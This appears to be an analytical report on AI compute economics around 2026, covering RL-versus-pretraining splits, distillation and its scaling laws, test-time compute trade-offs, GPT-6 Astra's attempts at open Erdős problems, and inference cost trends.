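Little information is available about the flagship models of 2026. In January, Kourabi and Patel expected OpenAI to progress faster now that it could scale pretraining again. Epoch AI had forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the gap between RL and pretraining was closing. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it doesn't normally publish training compute, so the forecast is hard to check.

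Developers have reached the frontier with very different splits. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5 per cent as much compute as pretraining. They think Google used more for Gemini 3, though still relatively little, and they put Alibaba's figure for Qwen at around 5 per cent. By contrast, xAI presented Grok 4 as using about equal compute for RL and pretraining.

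Progress became less dependent on the size of pretraining runs between late 2024 and late 2025, while reinforcement learning (RL) was still a small share of training and took little extra compute to scale. Once RL takes a quarter or half of training compute, scaling it further requires many more chips, just as a larger pretraining run does.

Pretraining quality matters as much as it did before. In both the chess and the Cursor experiments, the pretraining loss predicted the result of RL, so lowering the loss through better data or methods, without extra compute, should help RL too. Neither experiment tested this directly, because both lowered the loss by training for longer. If it holds, each improvement in pretraining would give the example laboratory both a better base model and larger gains from RL.

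### A split for the example laboratory

The laboratory needs an estimate of RL's value relative to pretraining, and the table applies the formula to four such estimates. The second column gives the value of a tenfold increase in RL compute as a fraction of the value of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The last column shows what the laboratory would lose by giving RL 35 per cent of its training chips instead of the best share, expressed as an equivalent loss of training chips.

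| Basis | Relative value of RL | Best RL share | Loss at a 35% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess models | 0.25–0.39 | 20–28% | 1–5% |
| Ord's comparison of o1 and earlier models | 0.33 | 25% | 2% |
| The same, with the RL slope doubled | 0.67 | 40% | under 1% |
| Epoch AI's view of early reasoning methods | 1 or more | 50% or more | 5% or more |

Ord's figure comes from his estimate that a 100-fold increase in pretraining is worth about as much as a million-fold increase in RL, so a tenfold increase in RL is worth a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. The doubled slope reflects ScaleRL's advantage over an older algorithm. The last row is probably too favourable to RL now, because Epoch AI was describing a period when RL runs were small and far from any limit.

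Giving RL 35 per cent of the training chips is a reasonable compromise, because it loses little under any of these estimates. In 90 days, the 65,000 chips left for pretraining would do about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation, and the 35,000 for RL would do about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 10 per cent. The even split assumed earlier would lose the equivalent of 12 per cent of the training chips if Ord is right, but only about 2 per cent if better methods have doubled the slope. An RL share of 5 per cent, close to Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would lose only about 20 per cent by Ord's figures. These limited losses may be why such different splits have all produced competitive models.

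The laboratory could also measure the slopes itself. It could complete 36 runs of 10^23 FLOP each, more than a thousand times the size of the chess runs, on its 400,000 experiment chips in between eight hours and a day, depending on utilisation. The results could guide the final run only if they held over a further thousandfold increase in compute.

The laboratory doesn't have to pretrain a new model every 90 days, since one base model can support several rounds of RL, as OpenAI seems to have shown. It could use the 65,000 chips for a single year-long pretraining run and the other 35,000 to continue RL on its existing model. The new base would get about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, four times as much as in a 90-day run. That is the top of the range that the comment that estimated Kimi K2's compute implies for GPT-4.5.

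A year-long run would finish with methods up to a year old. If methods improve by a factor of 1.5 to 3 a year, a 90-day run started nine months later would be 1.4 to 2.3 times as efficient, which reduces the long run's advantage from 4 times to between 1.8 and 3 times. By Ord's rule, the remaining advantage is still worth 6 to 27 times as much RL compute, while better software could provide 1.1 to 2.7 times as much over three years. The rule is rough, and the laboratory could make this gain only once, because the next year-long run would be no larger.

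## Distilling large models into smaller ones

A larger base model needs more compute for every answer. Distillation reduces this compute by training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, from text the teacher generated, or from the teacher's scores for the student's own attempts.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

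In ordinary pretraining, the model sees only the token that actually came next. Suppose that a text begins "the cat sat on the", and that a good model would give "mat" a probability of 50 per cent, "floor" 30 and "sofa" 20. Each pretraining text contains only one of these words, so a student would have to read many similar sentences to learn the odds. With distillation, the developer can give it all three probabilities at once. The loss for one token is

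loss = −τ² × Σ p_T(v) × ln p_S(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for that token. A temperature τ above 1 evens out both sets of probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens more weight. At a temperature of 1, a student that gives the three words probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent has a loss of 1.055. The loss is lowest, at 1.030, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

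This method needs a teacher whose probabilities the developer can read, usually its own model or an open one. It works best with large amounts of text, so developers often use it during pretraining. Google, Nvidia and Apple have reported better small models this way, though at least one research team found the opposite.

The teacher has to process every token that the student trains on, so the compute is approximately

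FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens used for distillation, and D_T is the number used to pretrain the teacher. The three terms are the compute used to train the student, run the teacher and pretrain the teacher. With an 8-billion-parameter student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher, running the teacher takes 2.9 times as much compute as training the student.

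### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how good a student such a budget can buy. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and fitted this law to the results:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T ÷ (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A ÷ N_S^α + B ÷ D_S^β)^γ

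L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses, and L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants. The law matched the measured losses to within about 1 per cent, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The last factor in the penalty shrinks towards zero as the student gets larger and trains on more tokens. The factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a stronger teacher is harder to imitate. Eventually they grow faster than the teacher's loss falls, and a better teacher then produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

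The teacher's size does not appear in the law. Two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students, so a developer should use whichever is cheaper to run.

The table shows how Busbridge and colleagues would divide a budget that has to cover pretraining the teacher, running it and training one student.

| Student's parameters | Total compute, FLOP | Best division |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 3 billion | 10^21 or less | Mostly pretraining the teacher |
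| Up to about 3 billion | 10^25 or more | Equal parts training the student and running the teacher, much less on pretraining the teacher |
| 10 billion or more | 10^21 or less | Mostly training the student |
| 10 billion or more | 10^25 or more | Equal parts for all three |

However, Busbridge and colleagues calculate that a developer that wants only one small model and has no teacher always gets a lower loss by using its whole compute budget to pretrain that model directly. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists, or when the teacher will also serve users or train several students. Even then, ordinary pretraining catches up once the budget is large enough, and that threshold rises with the student's size.

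The example laboratory already serves a large model, so it would need compute only to run the teacher and train the student. The law covers pretraining loss on web text, though, and a low loss doesn't guarantee that a small model can reason.

### Training on written reasoning

To teach reasoning, developers often fine-tune the student on the teacher's good answers, which takes only the teacher's text, not its probabilities.

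DeepSeek's R1 provided the best-known examples in January 2025. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the students included a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and four Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares the largest Qwen student with a Qwen model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. The distilled model did better on every benchmark and solved 72.6 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems.

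*s1* (2025) used a much smaller set of 1,000 reasoning examples, selected from 59,000. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares Qwen students trained on that set with DeepSeek's students. The table gives the percentage of problems each solved on AIME and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Student's parameters | AIME, 1,000 examples | AIME, 800,000 examples | GPQA, 1,000 examples | GPQA, 800,000 examples |
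|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.7 | 40.0 | 17.7 | 40.4 |
| 7 billion | 10.0 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 14 billion | 23.3 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 55.8 |
| 32 billion | 36.7 | 83.3 | 60.1 | 59.6 |

The 32-billion-parameter student did as well on science after training on 1,000 examples as on 800,000. It probably knew the science already and mainly needed to learn to reason at length before answering. On AIME, training on 800,000 examples more than doubled its score. The smallest students gained little from the 1,000 examples on either test.

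The AIME figures are noisy because a year's competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives 55.5 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter student and 69.7 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter one, well above the figures in the table.

Another weakness of training on the teacher's text is that the student gets no practice at recovering from mistakes the teacher would never make. If each step of an answer has an independent 1 per cent chance of such a mistake, an answer of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. The student can also pick up the teacher's style and confidence without becoming as accurate.

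### Scoring the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation avoids this problem by training on text that the student writes. The student attempts a task, as it would in RL. The teacher then processes the attempt in a single pass and calculates the probability it would have given to each token. The penalty for a token is

penalty = ln p_S(token) − ln p_T(token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 60 per cent and the teacher gives it 1 per cent, the penalty is 4.1. If both give it the same probability, the penalty is zero. The training algorithm then makes the heavily penalised tokens less likely. The average penalty is called the reverse KL divergence, and it is zero when the student behaves exactly like the teacher.

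Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the method with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. A 4-billion-parameter student model treated it as arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the words that started the wrong reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the text before it. An RL score would only have marked the whole attempt as a failure.

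Because the student gets feedback on every token, this takes much less compute than RL. Scoring doesn't require a complete attempt or a checkable answer, so the developer can train on short pieces of text and on tasks that no program can grade. The teacher processes existing text instead of generating it, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units much busier.

Alibaba compared the two methods on its 8-billion-parameter model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Both runs started from the same student, which had already trained on text from a teacher.

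| Training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, solved at least once in 64 attempts | GPQA | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 90.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Plus RL | 67.6 | 90.0 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave higher scores than RL with a tenth of the GPU-hours. Distillation slightly increased the number of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts, while RL didn't increase it. The RL result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that RL mostly sharpens existing skills.

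However, the 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher, which needed its own RL. Distillation therefore lets a developer reuse the compute it has already put into RL, but it can't replace the first large RL run.

Thinking Machines Lab reached a similar result with the same student model. On-policy distillation raised the model's AIME score from 60 to 70 per cent with about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The lab estimates that reaching 70 per cent by fine-tuning on more of a teacher's text would take 9 times as much compute, or about 30 times if the developer also had to generate the text. Both ratios depend on extending a trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million.

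Developers usually combine fine-tuning on the teacher's answers with on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation works poorly on a student that almost never writes the right token, because there is little good text to reinforce. Fine-tuning can first teach the student the new behaviour, and on-policy distillation then makes the student more reliable.

### Teachers of the same size

In 2026, several developers used distillation to combine skills without making the model smaller. RL in one field tends to weaken skills that a model learned in another. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a common solution, which is to train several copies of one base model with RL, each in a different field, and then distil them all into a single student.

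DeepSeek built V4 this way, according to the article. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is the largest example it describes, with more than ten specialised teachers. Z.ai used an earlier version of GLM-5 as the teacher to restore skills that the model had lost in later stages of RL. The article doesn't give scores for the merging step alone, so it is hard to say how much that step improved each model.

Training specialists separately and then merging them could suit a developer whose fixed stock of chips is spread over many sites, because the specialists' RL runs don't need fast links between them. If Alibaba's compute ratio held, the merging run would use much less compute than the RL runs that trained the specialists.

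A model can even be its own teacher. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor added a hint about the desired behaviour to the model's input, then trained the model to give the same output probabilities without the hint. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes self-distillation as an option when a stronger teacher is unavailable or too expensive. Self-distillation works because a model can sometimes judge an answer better than it can write one.

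Self-distillation can also shorten answers. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation taught a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model its teacher's shorter reasoning without reducing the model's performance. The experiment used one server with eight B200 chips. Shorter answers take less time to serve, without the losses that come from shrinking a model, though this was only an initial test.

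### Limits of small students

A student model seldom becomes better than its teacher, because it is trained only to imitate the teacher. The R1 paper concludes that further progress may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

Some of Busbridge and colleagues' student models, however, reached a lower loss than their teachers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes using versions of a weaker teacher from before and after RL, so that the student can learn from what RL changed. It is too early to count on this, but if it worked for the largest models, a laboratory could run RL on a small model, where rollouts take less compute, and transfer the improvement to a large one.

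According to Epoch AI, heavily distilled models also do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are more brittle overall than their scores suggest. The gap between small and large distilled models also depends on the benchmark. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* reports that R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 82 per cent of the competition problems in MATH, only about 10 points behind the 32-billion-parameter student. It was 19 points behind on GPQA, which needs more stored knowledge and on which random guessing scores 25 per cent.

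Epoch AI also expects that below some number of parameters, models are too small for strong general agentic work no matter how they are distilled. Nobody knows what that number is. It probably depends on the task, since a small model that can look up facts needs to store fewer of them.

### Distilling from a rival's model

A developer with few chips can save compute by distilling from a model that another company has trained. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of training on the outputs of its Claude models, against its terms of service. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

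OpenAI had made similar allegations about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies earlier that month (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). Anthropic later accused Alibaba of drawing 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies, including those four, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 (Defense One, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

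The accusations come from competitors and from a government that restricts chip exports to China. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published by China's state-run Global Times, the industry researcher Tian Feng replied that distillation is a standard technique. He called the allegations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Anthropic argues that the campaigns support export controls, because extracting capabilities at scale requires advanced chips. A rough calculation supports only part of this argument. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total 65 billion tokens. One training pass over those tokens, for a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token, would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 18,000 H100-hours at 30 per cent utilisation. A cluster of 2,048 chips, the size DeepSeek used for V3,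 could do that in about nine hours.

The base model needs far more chip-hours. DeepSeek used about 2.66 million to pretrain V3, nearly 150 times as many. Anthropic also describes developers using its models to generate RL tasks or grade the results, but the RL itself would still need many chips. Distillation therefore saves a follower much of the research and some of the RL, but it can't supply the base model.

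Just Security reports that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, although China has about 14 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and the United States has 74 per cent. It cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain why the gap is so small. How much distillation contributes is unknown, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure it. If chip supplies froze everywhere, followers could probably stay close behind the leaders by distilling their models, but would slow down when the leaders did.

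### Chips freed at the example laboratory

Distillation would mainly reduce the number of chips the example laboratory needs for serving. Suppose it serves all its users with a 70-billion-parameter model, distils that model into an 8-billion-parameter student, and runs both on H100s with 8-bit parameters. A typical request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 500. At the chips' calculated limits, the large model needs 0.57 chip-seconds to process the prompt and 0.44 to write the answer, about 1.0 in total. The student needs 0.06 and 0.17, about 0.24 in total.

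The student model has about a ninth of the large model's parameters but saves only three-quarters of the chip time. This is because most of the memory traffic comes from the attention cache, and the student's cache is two-fifths the size of the large model's. Both models would also benefit from using 4-bit numbers.

Suppose the student takes over requests that used half of the serving chips' time, and the large model has to redo a fifth of them because the student's answers are not good enough. Serving would then need

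500,000 × [0.5 + 0.5 × (0.24 + 0.2)] = 360,000 chips

This would free 140,000 chips. If they all went to the final run, it would grow from 2.3 × 10^26 to about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The student would save chips unless the large model had to redo more than about three-quarters of the student's answers. The laboratory also has to notice the bad answers, and users will receive the ones it misses.

Making the student takes little compute by comparison. Pretraining it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of the original final run. By Thinking Machines Lab's figures, teaching a student mathematical reasoning took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, including the teacher's compute. Using a thousand times as much to teach many more skills would still take less than 1 per cent of the original run's compute.

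A leading developer would free fewer chips, because it probably already serves small models. Anthropic says frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. If the example laboratory's student already handled half the load and a better one could handle 70 per cent, switching to it would free only about 78,000 of the 500,000 serving chips.

The savings also overlap with those from faster serving software. If better software had already reduced the serving fleet to 385,000 chips, introducing the student would free about 108,000 of them instead of 140,000.

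## Spending more compute on each answer

A laboratory can use the chips that a distilled model frees to serve more users or to put more compute into each answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists the forms that extra test-time compute can take: repeated samples, longer deliberation, search over partial solutions, checking and reranking. All of them work on a model that the laboratory has already trained, so they need no new training run, but they use extra compute for every answer.

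### Longer reasoning, search and several agents

The simplest method is to let the model write more intermediate steps before it answers. Chip time rises at least in proportion to the number of tokens, and usually faster, because the chip has to read a longer attention cache for each new token. Ord found that writing more steps raised the score of Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 on an AIME test by roughly 60 points for 100 times more inference, about the same rate as for o1. He also notes that for some combinations of model and test, scores level off below 80 per cent or climb more slowly.

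An error at any step of a long chain of reasoning can ruin the answer. Search reduces this risk by extending several partial solutions, scoring them and continuing from the most promising. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time almost never completes a 50-step task in one attempt. If a checker could judge each step immediately, the model could retry failed steps before moving on, and would need about 63 tries in total, an average of 1.25 per step. Search therefore works very well in board games and for code with good tests, but badly where nobody can tell a good first step from a bad one.

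A system can also divide a task among several copies of a model. Each copy keeps a shorter history, which saves memory bandwidth, but the copies have to pass information to one another and often read the same files twice. The evidence on whether this improves results is mixed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites a test on 492 unproved conjectures about integer sequences, in which an agent that could delegate work, keep notes and make plans did no better than a basic one.

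### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 22 |
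| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,302 |

While the chance of success is small, doubling the number of attempts nearly doubles it. After that, each extra attempt adds less and less.

The formula assumes that every problem is equally hard, but real problems vary in difficulty. If Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter model had had the same 55 per cent chance on every AIME problem, it would almost certainly have solved all of them within 64 attempts. It solved 90 per cent.

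The formula also counts a success whenever a right answer appears somewhere among the attempts, and someone still has to find it. Suppose a checker accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability f, and the system returns the first answer that the checker accepts. Then

chance that the returned answer is right = pa ÷ [pa + (1 − p)f]

If the model is right 1 per cent of the time and the checker judges both right and wrong answers correctly 95 per cent of the time, the returned answer is right only 16 per cent of the time. Making more attempts does not raise this figure. It only ensures that the checker eventually accepts something. If the checker accepted only one in 1,000 wrong answers, the figure would rise to 91 per cent. For the returned answer to be reliable, the checker's rate of false acceptances has to be well below the model's success rate, so harder problems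 need a better checker.

When there is no checker, the system can make many attempts and take a vote, choosing the most common answer. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer and the model answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. A majority of 25 attempts will be right about 85 per cent of the time. But if the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only about 15 per cent of the time, so voting makes the result worse. Voting also requires short answers that a program can compare, which rules out most essays, designs and long pieces of software.

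### When to stop and start again

A developer with a fixed token budget must choose between running one attempt for longer and starting several shorter ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) provides a reference for this choice by comparing agents' scores with the tokens they use and converting the scores into Elo ratings.

If an agent makes ten independent attempts at a task and then one more, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best. The best of the ten therefore beats the single attempt with odds of 10 to 1, which the Elo scale defines as a difference of 400 points. By the same reasoning, taking the best of several independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute, whatever the task and however the scores are distributed. Continuing one attempt is a better use of tokens than starting new ones only while the agent's rating rises faster than this.

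Suppose an agent gains 600 points when its budget rises from 100,000 to a million tokens, but only 200 more when it rises from one million to ten million. With ten million tokens to spend, one long attempt scores 200 points higher than a single attempt of a million tokens, while the best of ten attempts of a million tokens each scores 400 points higher. The developer should stop each attempt at about the length where a tenfold increase in tokens adds only 400 points, and spend the remaining tokens on more attempts. This rule depends on a scorer that can pick out the best attempt.

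EdgeBench, a related study, fitted an S-shaped curve to agents' raw scores over time. The curve describes how the scores improved, but raw scores don't show whether the tokens would have achieved more if used elsewhere.

### Trading training compute for inference

Extra test-time compute can substitute for a larger training run, within limits. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained agents of many sizes to play the board game Hex and varied how much they searched before each move. For every tenfold increase in training compute, the agents could play equally well with roughly a tenth of the search compute.

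Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, extended the Hex experiments and studied four other techniques, including repeated attempts and smaller models trained on more data. They expected these trades to be possible for models like GPT-4:

| Kind of task | More inference per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10–100× | about 10× |
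| Sequential reasoning, or tasks that divide into parts | 100–1,000× | about 100× |
| Solutions that are cheap to check | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000× |

These figures are one source of the rule Ord used to compare RL with pretraining, that 1,000 times more inference is worth about 100 times more training. That rule is the unfavourable end of the second row, and Jones's result is closer to an even exchange. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord estimates that ten times more inference is worth between 3 and 10 times more pretraining, so matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take between 100 and 10,000 times more inference.

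Both studies behind the rule also came out before reasoning models, and much of the evidence comes from the board game Hex. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the trade between training and inference compute disappears in Hex as agents approach perfect play. They expected combinations of techniques to save at most a factor of 100 to 1,000, because most techniques help in overlapping ways. They also excluded tasks that need specific facts, since a model can't recall what it never learned by thinking for longer.

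More recent results roughly agree with the first row. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models by training compute on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of the science test. To score 70 per cent, a model trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens, while one trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. The model trained with a tenth of the compute therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens, though MIRI gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. Part of the gap may come from better data and methods in the larger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

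Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many answers the laboratory needs. Suppose that using 30 times as much compute for inference matches a tenfold increase in training compute. A 10,000-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP, so an answer 30 times as long takes an extra 4 × 10^16. Making the example laboratory's final training run ten times larger would take an extra 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Longer answers would therefore add less compute in total for up to about 50 billion answers, or about 17 billion if inference keeps the chips only a third as busy as training does.

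For a few thousand research problems, then, extra inference takes far less compute than a larger training run to get better answers. For a product that answers billions of questions, the larger run would eventually save more compute than it used, but the example laboratory would need its whole fleet to complete that run in 90 days.

### GPT-6 Astra on open Erdős problems

Most of the impressive results achieved with a lot of compute per answer come from AI companies, which rarely disclose how much they spent or how often they failed. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi called the results OpenAI announced in August 2026 fantastic for $2,000, but noted that the figure leaves out failed attempts and the cost of developing the model.

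Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more transparent test. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of the many hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and important. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a proof assistant. Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, so these problems are close to the best case for repeated attempts.

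Five models each got one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Astra's solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. At $300 an attempt, Astra's 68 attempts would cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

The budgets were larger than Epoch AI had intended. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by excluding a third solution, which had cost $405. Astra might have paced its work differently if it had been shown its true remaining budget.

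Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Spending eleven times as much solved two and a half times as many problems, and the average cost per problem solved rose from about $10,000 to $44,000. Some of the money went on repeating problems that Astra had already solved, so a developer that wanted only new solutions could have spent somewhat less.

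The failures show more clearly where the returns diminish. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at the five problems it solved. It made 172 attempts at 56 others, between two and five per problem, and all of them failed. If every attempt at every problem had had the same chance of success, about 7 per cent, those 172 attempts would have produced about 12 solutions. Most of the problems were much harder for Astra than the five it solved. With no success in 172 attempts, its average chance on them is probably below 2 per cent per attempt. At that rate, Astra would need 35 or more attempts for an even chance of solving a given problem.

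The budget for each attempt matters as well as the number of attempts. Astra's six solutions to problem 74 cost between $47 and $271, and a limit of $100 would have cut off four of them. Formal checking uses some of the budget, because the model has to translate its argument into Lean and sometimes prove standard results that the Lean library lacks. OpenAI's solution to an earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

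Even so, repeated failure by one model is weak evidence that a problem is out of reach. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, counting those from Epoch AI's own attempts. Many of the solutions appeared in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs.

### Whether the cost per answer persists

Ord estimated how much of the benefit of reasoning models comes from longer answers by comparing Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier Sonnet model that he takes to be its base. On the hardest problems in the MATH test, the reasoning model scored 34 points higher. Its lead was 6 points when both models used the same number of tokens, and the other 28 came from answers up to 30 times as long. On a mock AIME test, 4 points remained at equal length and 45 came from longer answers. The split was more even on GPQA Diamond, at 9 and 15.

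If later progress also comes from spending more compute on each answer, each improvement will multiply the cost of every answer, and selling more answers won't spread that cost. Ord notes that many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI and doubts that most would pay more than about $10. That would allow only one tenfold increase in compute per answer before further increases had to wait for cheaper tokens.

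Redwood Research disputes that rising bills make AI unaffordable. It estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50 per cent time horizon for about 3 per cent of what a human would cost, and that this share has not risen as the models have improved. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that a model can use more tokens either to do the same task better or to do a larger task, for which a human would also charge more.

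But Redwood's figure applies at the horizon, and costs can rise steeply beyond it. If the chance of success halves with each additional horizon's worth of work, an AI will complete a task five horizons long about once in 32 attempts. At 3 per cent of the human price per attempt, those 32 attempts cost 96 per cent of the human price. Making attempts ten times cheaper would move the break-even point only from about five horizons to about eight. Real tasks don't follow this pattern exactly. Even near its horizon, GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, and repeating an attempt doesn't help with those.

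Epoch AI replied to Ord that the cost of any given task soon falls. Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. That is at the low end of Epoch AI's general estimate of 5 to 10 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same range for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

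Epoch AI describes a hypothetical task that costs $50,000 at first. At the fast end of the trend, it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two, though Epoch AI says the trend may slow.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured prices differently and found a much slower fall. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a token changed at a fixed level of capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. Nearly all of the fall came in 2025, and most of it in the few months when notable new models arrived. The estimate also depends on which benchmarks are included. Excluding six that may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the calculation it cut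 the estimated yearly fall from 59 to 32 per cent.

Zhu's data do not establish that the price of completing a task fell at constant quality, but they are not evidence that it stayed the same either. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's (2026) estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

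Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu's main index tracks the list prices of everything on sale. Prices per token also leave out savings from shorter answers, which accounted for all of the savings in Epoch AI's FrontierMath example. It is therefore plausible that, for tasks that resemble benchmarks, the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of several each year.

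A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips should expect less than that, because it gets no newer chips. Scarcity could also raise prices even if each task takes less chip time.

### How many long tasks the example laboratory can serve

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's 3.4 million newest Nvidia chips could generate if they all served Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. It calculates speed from whichever is slower, arithmetic or memory traffic, then scales the result to match 111 real test runs. Those runs implied that the chips reach about 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic rate and 30 per cent of their memory bandwidth.

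These chips make up about 40 per cent of the world's supply, roughly 8 million H100-equivalents. If the example laboratory's 500,000 serving chips were H100s, they would have a sixteenth of that capacity. The last column of the table counts tasks in which the model writes a total of ten million tokens over many requests.

| Tokens read and written per request | World's newest Nvidia chips, tokens/s | Example laboratory, tokens/s | Ten-million-token tasks a day |
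|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 1.25 billion | 10.8 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 375 million | 3.2 million |
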